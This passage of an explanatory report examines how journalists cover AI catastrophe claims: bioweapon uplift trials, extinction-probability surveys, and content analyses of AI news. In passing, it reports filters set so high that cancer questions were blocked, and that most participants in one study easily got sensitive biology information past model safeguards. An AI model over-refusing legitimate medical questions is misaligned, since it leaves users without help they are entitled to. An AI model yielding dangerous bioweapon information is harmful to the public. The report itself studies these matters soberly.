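The second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, described in February 2026 how several companies had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop such weapons. Such a precaution is good evidence that a company is worried, but a reporter who presents it as a finding that the model *can* help build a weapon is treating a possibility that was not ruled out as proven.

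Precautions can also hinder legitimate use. Gates told Klein that Anthropic had set the filters on two of its newest models too high, so people who asked about cancer ended up with a smaller model. In the same interview he called for compulsory safeguards, which is consistent with his criticism. Filters have trouble telling medical questions from dangerous ones, and Gates acknowledged this difficulty to NBC when he said he wished good and bad intentions were easier to distinguish.

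In September 2026 Anthropic published details of five cases from real use. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) said that scientists in these cases had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder, a physician, rightly asked whether the company had caught a weapons programme, since research that could support a weapon can also support a vaccine. MIT Technology Review, apparently summarising the same disclosure, wrote that users had asked how to make dangerous pathogens. That wording implies an intention and leaves out that the users were scientists, and trials with novices reveal least about people with scientific training.

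The morning after Gounder's article, Axios published *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The story's one-line summary was that biosecurity guardrails are hard to build "when you don't know how some AI systems will act". Unpredictable AI is a reason to fear loss of control, but the harder problem in preventing misuse is that nobody knows what the user intends.

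Companies have since started to ask the narrower question of whether a new model adds to the danger from models already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which Beam's developer compared how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, each helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a known virus. The trial was small, covered one pathogen and produced no statistically significant result. Even a clear finding that Beam helped no more than Kimi K3 would show only that releasing Beam would add little danger, because both models might still be dangerous.

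### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test so far, which took place in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

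Three of the five tasks formed the core of the work. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of those without it (6.6%).

Too few participants finished for the trial to show that AI does not help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but only nine people did in total. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The researchers calculate that a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

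Other measurements leaned towards some benefit. In the AI group, 69% grew cells to the required standard, against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated a likely gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range of uncertainty from a moderate loss to a gain of 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues conclude that the AI of mid-2025 brought a modest benefit and did not substantially increase the completion of complex procedures, and the data would not support a much stronger conclusion.

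Participants who had AI came to see it as less useful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Zhang and colleagues reported a very different result in the same month. Their 57 novices worked only on a computer, answering biology questions and solving programming problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of four sets of questions. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, so the result does not mean that novices with AI would match experts with AI. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

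Zhang and colleagues also report that nearly 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards. That is worrying, but only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model with Anthropic's stricter protections, so the figure mostly reflects older safeguards.

| Study | Participants | Task | AI compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
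| RAND, 2024 | A dozen teams | Written attack plans | Internet | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | Internet | Small gains, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Internet | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | Internet | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
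| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small number of novices | Written plan | Another AI model | Not significant |

A journalist could cite one study from February 2026 for the headline "AI makes amateurs four times better at dangerous biology" and another from the same month for "AI no help to amateurs in virus lab". The results don't contradict each other, because answering questions about an experiment is a different skill from doing it. Neither study establishes what a trained biologist could do with AI, and both relied mainly on models released by mid-2025.

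### Is practical skill still a barrier?

People who think the danger is less immediate usually point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by working in a lab and can't easily learn from a text. The popularity of YouTube in the laboratory trial fits this view, since a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. The history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, also fits. The cult killed people with a nerve agent, but it is not known to have killed anyone with the biological weapons it tried in the early 1990s.

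Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the need for tacit knowledge is a poor safeguard. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent biological catastrophes, and have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, because nine of 153 beginners completed the core tasks without a human teacher, five of them without AI. That rate is low, but a terrorist campaign can succeed even if most of its recruits fail.

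In a second SecureBio article, written with RAND and titled *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined what the chatbots told the trial's participants. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were right more often. The title overstates the trial's result by implying that it showed no uplift. The finding matters to the dispute because wrong advice is a barrier that should shrink with each new model, whereas a better chatbot would help only a little with a lack of manual skill. Bad advice and lack of skill probably both contributed to the beginners' failures. Finding out whether beginners can turn correct advice into successful experiments would take another laboratory trial with current models.

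The two SecureBio articles are not neutral sources, and SecureBio staff also helped run the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, so the three should not count as independent confirmation. The laboratory trial also had funders with a stake in the results, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

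The trial did not test whether an attacker could obtain the materials, which is a separate obstacle. Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory and supplies, including some they did not need. A real attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention, which is harder if suppliers check their customers. Gounder lists the screening of DNA orders among the gaps in American protection.

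Making a dangerous virus would not necessarily lead to hundreds of millions of deaths, because the toll would depend on how the virus spread, how soon doctors noticed it, and whether vaccines and treatments worked. None of the uplift studies measured these factors, so they can't support or refute Gates's figures.

His statement about present ability is easier to assess. The laboratory trial does not contradict it, because the trial ended in August 2025 and Gates said the threshold was crossed in early 2026. A newspaper that presented the trial's result as a rebuttal would mislead its readers. The published trials do not confirm his statement either. In Constantin's account, Gates supported his claim about cyberattacks by naming particular models and describing the software flaws they had found. For biology, he described what small groups could now do but cited no comparable demonstration.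 An interviewer could have asked him which test had persuaded him, and whether the people in it were beginners or biologists.

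## How the press reports probabilities of extinction

Gates put no probability on the billion deaths he warned of, but others who warn about AI do. Hinton, for example, gives 10% to 20% within three decades, and Hubinger gives more than 10% within one. AI researchers call such a figure a "p(doom)", for probability of doom. Kaste introduced the term to public radio listeners as "sort of joking AI slang" in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, but newspapers usually report the numbers seriously.

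Most percentages in the news come from counts or from tested models. If a hospital reports a 10% death rate for an operation, one patient in ten died. If a weather service forecasts a 10% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days with that forecast. Nobody can count or check in this way for human extinction, because it has never happened and no one would be left to check the forecast if it did.

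"A 10% chance of extinction" is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly one person believes something. Someone who gives 10% is about as confident of extinction as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Two well-informed people can give very different numbers without either making a calculation error. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the source of the most quoted figure of this kind, asked researchers for their "current best guesses". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls the numbers "guesstimates" and lists them from 0% for LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. It puts Hinton at about 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts him at 10% to 20%, so lists of these numbers need checking.

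### What changes the number

A probability of extinction means little without a time period. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, but spread over a century it is about 0.1% a year. If the ten-year risk continued unchanged for a century, it would reach 65%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many experts give no period.

The definition of the outcome matters about as much, because a newspaper could use "AI doom" to mean either human extinction or a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause such a disaster.

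The form of the question also affects people's answers. In one experiment, researchers told people about some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that to her knowledge this result has appeared only once, and that someone who really meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Her reply is a reasonable defence of the surveys, but it doesn't eliminate the effect.

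Finally, the probability depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly reworded version of one of the AI Impacts questions to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. It received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

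The survey included more than one question about extinction. For the general question, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5%. AI Impacts reported that 48% of respondents gave it at least 10% and 25% gave it zero.

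Smaller groups, chosen at random, also got one of two direct questions. One was about the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...", and the median of 149 answers was 5%. The other was about the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median of 162 answers was 10%.

Those medians are odd because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be due to chance, or that people found a specific scenario more likely than a general one. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace noted that the median was close to the divide between answers of 5% and 10%, so a few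 responses could have moved it to either figure.

A median of 10% means that at least half of the people gave 10% or more. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from loss of control is therefore based on the answers of about 81 people. On the survey's other direct question, at least half gave 5% or less, which would have supported a much calmer headline.

The low response rate is a bigger problem than the small sample. AI Impacts picked the 162 at random from its respondents, and a random sample of that size is usually within about eight percentage points of the whole group. But 83% of the researchers it contacted never replied, and nobody knows what they would have said.

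The figure reached a mass audience on 24 March 2023, in a New York Times essay by a historian and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10% chance of crashing. They wrote that "over 700" people had answered the survey and that half of "those surveyed" gave a 10% or greater chance of extinction, and they kept the survey's words about disempowerment in brackets. But most of the 700 never saw the question about control. The essay also described them as researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", when AI Impacts had chosen them for publishing at a conference. The plane comparison makes the estimate seem more reliable than it is, because aircraft engineers have crash records and tested models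 to work from.

The figure also appeared elsewhere, sometimes with less detail:

- Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023) repeated the essay's sentence and the plane in South Africa three weeks later, still with 700 researchers.
- Harris himself, one of the essay's authors, said in a presentation that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". He had turned the respondents into the whole profession and left out disempowerment, though he did keep the part about control.
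- BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* reported that presentation and dropped the 10% from its headline. This is a rare case of a distortion that makes a number too small, because "could" fits anyone who gave more than zero, and on the general question that was about three-quarters.

At least one journalist had looked up the source of the figure. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* reports that Kara Swisher, a technology reporter, told Harris it came from a single question with "around 150 responses" in a survey that was not peer-reviewed. "Don't trust one survey," Harris answered.

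### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six venues, offered them $50, and got 2,778 replies (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers both surveys and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025.

| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
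|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of AI that outdoes humans at every task is "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | Not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Harris's number held up fairly well. When the question about control drew four times as many answers, about half of respondents again gave at least 10%. But he misdescribed who had answered and what they had been asked.

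Headlines in January 2024 introduced a new error. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported the median as if the researchers had jointly calculated a risk. Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* wrote that a majority thought the chance was 5%, when a majority thought it was 5% *or more*. The difference is large: the average answer to the first direct question was 16.2%, more than three times the median. TIME's *Katja Grace* reported the result correctly in about the same space, with "at least 5%" and "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes".

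Some researchers objected to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who declined to participate because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. The magazine also reported that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

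Grace has good answers to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", 95% of those who began answering finished, and people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Her answer about what respondents had in mind is weaker. She accepts in the *FAQ* that some may have meant disasters other than literal extinction, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction", as nearly every headline did, can mislead.

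### The 3% who name extinction first

In April 2026 a Nature feature, *AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?*, reported that about 3% of AI scientists name extinction as their top worry. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by University College London.

The team emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories. Existential risk made up 3.4% of the answers, or roughly 126 people. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

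The 3.4% depends on how the team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding them to the 3.4% would give at most 12%, and probably less, because one answer could count in several categories. A researcher who feared a terrorist with an AI-designed virus might have been counted under malicious use.

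Each team has criticised the other's methods. O’Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could see the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Grace says the London survey's response rate was only 4%, although the London team reports 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because the higher one includes everybody who started the survey and the lower one only the responses that the team analysed.

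The survey findings "half give at least a 10% chance" and "3% name it as their top worry" can both be true of the same people. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 10% chance of eventually causing extinction and is certain to flood elections with fake videos. Asked for their top worry, all 100 might well choose the videos because they are already here, and 0% would name extinction. Conversely, someone who gives extinction a 1% chance may worry about it more than anything else because it would be so bad.

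In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. False information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe ranked seventh. Yet between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad.

The London result can therefore mislead in the other direction. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote a popular article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not". But the survey question allowed only one worry, so it can't show that researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat. Similarly, a poll in which few people name cancer as their biggest worry wouldn't show that people aren't concerned about cancer.

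### Experts and skilled forecasters

If AI researchers have no special skill at prediction, an alternative is to ask people who do. The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In its 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts.

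The gap may partly reflect who took part, since 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Discussion does not seem to close the gap. In spring 2023, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 11 people who were worried about AI debated its risks with 11 sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

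The superforecasters' record on AI is poor so far. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, they had given an average chance of 9.7% to advances in AI that then happened, while the experts had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to doubt their estimates of extinction risk, which also depends on how people and governments respond.

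By 2026 experts and superforecasters were much closer on related questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave nearly identical forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked in May and June how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the probability at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%.

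The same survey asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Their medians depended heavily on the period and on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An editor could truthfully attribute either 0.08% or 10% from this table to the same experts. None of the figures is a probability of extinction, because nine-tenths of humanity could survive the event they refer to.

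Even specialists can misreport such numbers. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of this series of surveys, described one result as a 23% chance, and the institute had to correct it. The panellists had actually predicted what share of the panel would later choose a given answer.

### Are the numbers worth printing?

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in a September 2026 interview with AFP, whose story Geo News carried. He has a strong case if "scientific" means testable. No experiment produced these figures, and a change of wording can change them considerably. Dietterich similarly doubts that most survey respondents do a careful risk analysis before answering.

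A forecast without a number is still a guess, however. In the same interview Abbass said the situation was "still controllable", which is also a forecast, but harder to compare with other people's. Phrases such as "a real possibility" hide disagreement. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent found in 1951 that colleagues who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. If Hinton said only that extinction was a real possibility, readers could not tell whether he agreed with the superforecasters or with Yudkowsky.

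Grace mainly argues that every policy on AI already relies on guesses about the future, so it is better to make them openly. The surveys also disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. She does not think the forecasts are very reliable, and would do more research before acting on the exact figures. *Nature and the machines*, a reply to a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, adds that influential voices should consider the consequences of being wrong.

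How accurate an estimate of the chance of extinction needs to be depends on the decision it is used for. A rough guess is enough for deciding whether to fund research on prevention, because either a 1% or a 10% chance would justify the funding. A guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten is a much poorer basis for a costly measure that makes sense at 10% but not at 1%.

### What the story has to include

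A reader can use one of these numbers only if the story gives a few details with it:

- who made the estimate and, for a survey, how many people answered that particular question and what share of those invited took part;
- what outcome they were estimating, because extinction, disempowerment and the death of a tenth of humanity are different things;
- the period, or the fact that the question set none;
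- any condition, such as rapid progress in AI by 2030;
- how widely the answers varied, and that they are personal judgements.

A news story can give the context for a probability of extinction in a few sentences. The New York Times essay could have said that AI Impacts asked 162 researchers who had published machine-learning papers how likely it was that people would ever lose control of AI and die out or be permanently disempowered. About half guessed 10% or more. When a similar group got a broader question, at least half guessed 5% or less. Five in six of the researchers invited to the survey never replied.

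## What studies of AI coverage have measured

Researchers try to measure how often newspapers print catastrophe claims through content analysis, in which people or software sort many news texts by fixed rules and count what they contain. The studies that counted catastrophe claims separately found them in only a small part of AI coverage. Other studies describe the coverage as increasingly alarmed, and many older ones describe it as promotional. These findings differ mostly because the researchers counted different things at different times.

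### How common catastrophe claims are

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the widest count. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by 168 outlets in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found some harm or risk in 16,312 of the articles, summarised each harm, and sorted the summaries into categories that two of the researchers had developed by hand on a sample of 1,060.

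Of the 42,853 AI articles studied, about 2.8% mentioned existential risk. It ranked fifth of the six risk categories compared, appearing in 7.2% of the articles that reported harm. Societal risks such as job losses and election fakes appeared in 50.6% of those articles, legal problems such as privacy and discrimination in 32.9%, and environmental risks in 1.9%.

The rank is somewhat uncertain because the researchers compared only six of their twelve categories, the ones GPT-4o could recognise well enough, and in their test it still put about 15% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. The existential category covered extinction, loss of control and AI that works against human interests. The researchers put instructions for biological weapons under "content safety", along with hate speech and sexual deepfakes. An article about a terrorist who makes a virus with a chatbot's help might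 therefore not have counted as existential, so the true figure for catastrophe claims of both kinds is probably somewhat higher than 2.8%.

A study that relied on human readers arrived at a similar number. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, chose one quality paper and one tabloid from each of four countries:

- the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post in the United States;
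- the Guardian and the Sun in Britain;
- the Süddeutsche Zeitung and Bild in Germany;
- the Tages-Anzeiger and Blick in Switzerland.

Eleven trained coders read the articles these newspapers printed about AI between November 2020 and November 2022. They kept the 1,588 that offered some interpretation of AI and recorded every frame they found, 6,841 in all. The most common frame was progress, at 35.5%, which usually meant AI as a practical help. Another frame, "boon and bane", covered the extremes, from AI as a cure for everything to AI as the downfall of humanity. In this frame, the coders recorded 802 euphoric statements and 277 apocalyptic ones, which made up 4% of all the frames.

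Scientists were more euphoric about AI than the newspapers as a whole. When they used the boon-and-bane frame, they were euphoric 97 times and apocalyptic 21 times. The sample ends thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and months before Hinton left Google. It therefore describes scientists' standing in the press when most of them were still promoting AI.

For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal for 40 features each. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. About 9% raised unforeseen risks or portrayed AI as a runaway train. By far the most common complaint, made in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work very well.

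The coders recorded a danger the same way whether an article presented it as possible or certain. The study therefore can't show how often reporters turned "could" into "will", and neither can the other counts.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Newspapers reported fears of losing control of AI long before 2022. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found that such fears grew alongside hopes for healthcare. But Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies in 2023, found that coverage was largely positive and focused on economics.

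Vicsek and colleagues found less enthusiastic coverage in the year before ChatGPT. More articles stressed AI's benefits (46%) than its costs (37%), but grand promises were rare, and less common than statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. One article in the Times described IBM's Watson, a system once promoted as a marvel, as an example of "technological hype and hubris". The three newspapers were also publishing less about AI than at the 2019 peak, though coverage surged in 2023.

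*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. It used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. Software then labelled each of 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation it described. In "artists warn against AI images", for example, it would label a warning, a speaker and a topic. Linguists also call these labels frames, but they are much narrower than Entman's, since a "warning" label doesn't identify a cause or remedy.

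The share of warnings tripled after ChatGPT's release. The proportion of articles with any language about danger rose less, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two annotators read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period, and judged what role AI played in them. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it.

Much of the increase came from sentences about ordinary misuse, including email fraud and cheating in exams. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the danger sentences. These are the closest to catastrophe claims, but a reporter who writes about "the dangers of AI" without naming any is not necessarily saying that AI could kill everyone.

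The sample ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. The study therefore includes coverage of the pause letter and of Hinton's departure from Google, but almost none of the coverage of the statement. One of the three researchers, Johanna Björklund, had publicly criticised the pause letter. Her criticism doesn't affect the software's counts, but readers may want to consider it when judging the researchers' description of the coverage as alarmist.

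The rise in the number of articles matters more to readers than the rise in the percentage with danger language. The sites published an average of 132 AI articles a month before ChatGPT and 842 after. Given the percentages above, articles containing danger language would have risen from about 50 a month to about 380, more than sevenfold, although their share of AI coverage grew by only seven percentage points. Part of the growth may be an artefact, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which seems to favour recent pages.

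Roe and Perkins studied 671 British headlines from January to May 2023. Vicsek and colleagues cite the result as a sign that risks were getting more emphasis in Britain too.

*Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen, examined coverage in the New York Times, de Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The reporting mixed fascination with unease, so neither "hype" nor "alarm" describes it well. It tended to treat AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, which the two researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability". All three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

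Magalhães argues that journalists served big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more room to people who want to resist it. This criticism is about emphasis, so counting articles can't settle it. It also applies to catastrophe stories, because a reporter who asks only whether superintelligence will be safe assumes that somebody will build it. The signatories of the October 2025 statement were trying to prevent it from being built.

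### Who interprets AI in the news

In the hand-coded articles that Zai and colleagues studied, which predate ChatGPT, journalists did most of the interpreting themselves. The reporter or columnist was the speaker for 62.6% of the frames, compared with 13.4% for business people, 11.5% for scientists and 3.2% for politicians. Journalists also made 175 of the 277 apocalyptic statements, while scientists made 21.

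The researchers also used software to identify the speakers in the articles and compared the results with the coders'. In the software's count, politicians were the largest group, at 32.8%, and journalists made up 14.6%, less than in the coders' count. The software looked for named people who were the subject of a sentence, so it could count a president whom an article only discussed and miss reporters, who seldom name themselves. The Canadian study of Bengio's and Hinton's prominence has some of the same weakness.

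The tone of an article is associated with whom it quotes. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of articles stressed benefits when everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. A story about a new product is likely to be positive and to quote its developer anyway, so this difference does not show that quoting a developer makes a story positive. There is some evidence that reporters can resist their sources' influence. At the New York Times, 38% of articles that quoted only people with a stake still stressed the costs, compared with 7% at the Wall Street Journal.

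Former employees of AI companies appeared in 32 of the 208 articles, and 56% of those 32 mainly stressed costs. Activists appeared in eight articles, seven of which mainly stressed costs. People like Coxon and Kokotajlo were therefore familiar sources before either man spoke out, although the complaints of earlier sources were often about ethics.

Coverage also depends on a small number of people. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research by Brennen and colleagues in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space that American and British media gave to such experts. They also cite Nguyen and Hekman, who found that Cade Metz had written more than 200 of the 3,098 articles they studied from four outlets over 11 years. Metz conducted the interview that announced Hinton's departure from Google. When one journalist writes roughly one in 15 of the articles in a sample, his interests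 can look like a trend across the media.

### Differences between left and right

Right-wing outlets mention existential risk a little more often than left-wing ones. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found it in 9.1% of harm-reporting articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing outlets, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. In Oceania the figure for right-wing outlets was 23.1%, but the sample included very few of their articles. Outlets the website rated least biased reported less on nearly every kind of risk.

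*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, looks more closely at American outlets. It covers six countries and 12,385 articles that reported harm, again from January 2022 to October 2024. The American part includes 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. GPT-4o sorted the harms into seven categories from a risk list compiled at MIT. Extinction falls under a broad category for unsafe, failing or limited AI systems, which also includes chatbots that make mistakes. That whole category made up 20% of the American coverage.

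In that category, left-wing outlets' articles were about AI that didn't work properly, such as a chatbot with "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while right-wing outlets' articles were more about dangerous abilities, loss of control and the destruction of humankind. Two outlets could therefore have the same score in this category while disagreeing about whether AI was too weak or too powerful.

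Malicious use was the largest category for right-wing outlets, at 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% on the left. The researchers' examples from the right are mostly about governments or companies using AI to promote left-wing views, while those from the left are mostly about far-right propaganda. The higher percentage therefore doesn't show that the right worries more about terrorists with AI. Articles about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons were very rare, and the researchers mention them only on the left.

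Both studies come from one team and use the same database over the same period, so they do not independently confirm that the right is more interested in extinction. The American right-wing sample is also small, at under 6% of the articles. Roe and Perkins found no strong political divide in British headlines about AI in 2023. An earlier study of British coverage by Brennen and colleagues did find a divide, with right-leaning outlets emphasizing economics and national security and left-leaning outlets emphasizing discrimination and privacy, but the study was not about catastrophe.

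### Differences between countries

North American news is gloomier about AI than news elsewhere, but it is also gloomier about other subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published from January 2022 to early September 2024. They had two AI models state the moral of each article in one sentence, and classed morals about risk, ethics, regulation or harm as cautionary.

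North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles from other regions to have a cautionary moral. Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles mainly about other subjects to test whether this was a reaction to AI in particular. They estimated that a North American article had a 33% chance of being negative if it was about AI and a 41% chance if it wasn't. In the other regions, the chance was at most 15% for AI articles and 25% for the rest. The gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points after they controlled for tone.

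These comparison articles all came from the same search for "AI", so they aren't a fair sample of everything a newspaper prints. The two models also often chose different keywords for the same article, though the gap remained when Piper and Pearman analysed each model separately. The result is still a good reason not to conclude from a year of American headlines that journalists have turned against AI, since the same newspapers treat other subjects more harshly.

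Regions rank differently on how cautionary their AI coverage is and on how often it mentions existential risk. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.0% of harm-reporting articles from Europe and the Middle East, compared with 6.7% from North America. The Middle Eastern outlets in Piper and Pearman's study were less cautionary than the North American ones. Both findings can be true if Middle Eastern outlets run fewer negative stories about AI but mention existential risk in a larger share of them. However, the two studies used different outlets, so the contrast may not mean much.

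### Why some studies find hype and others alarm

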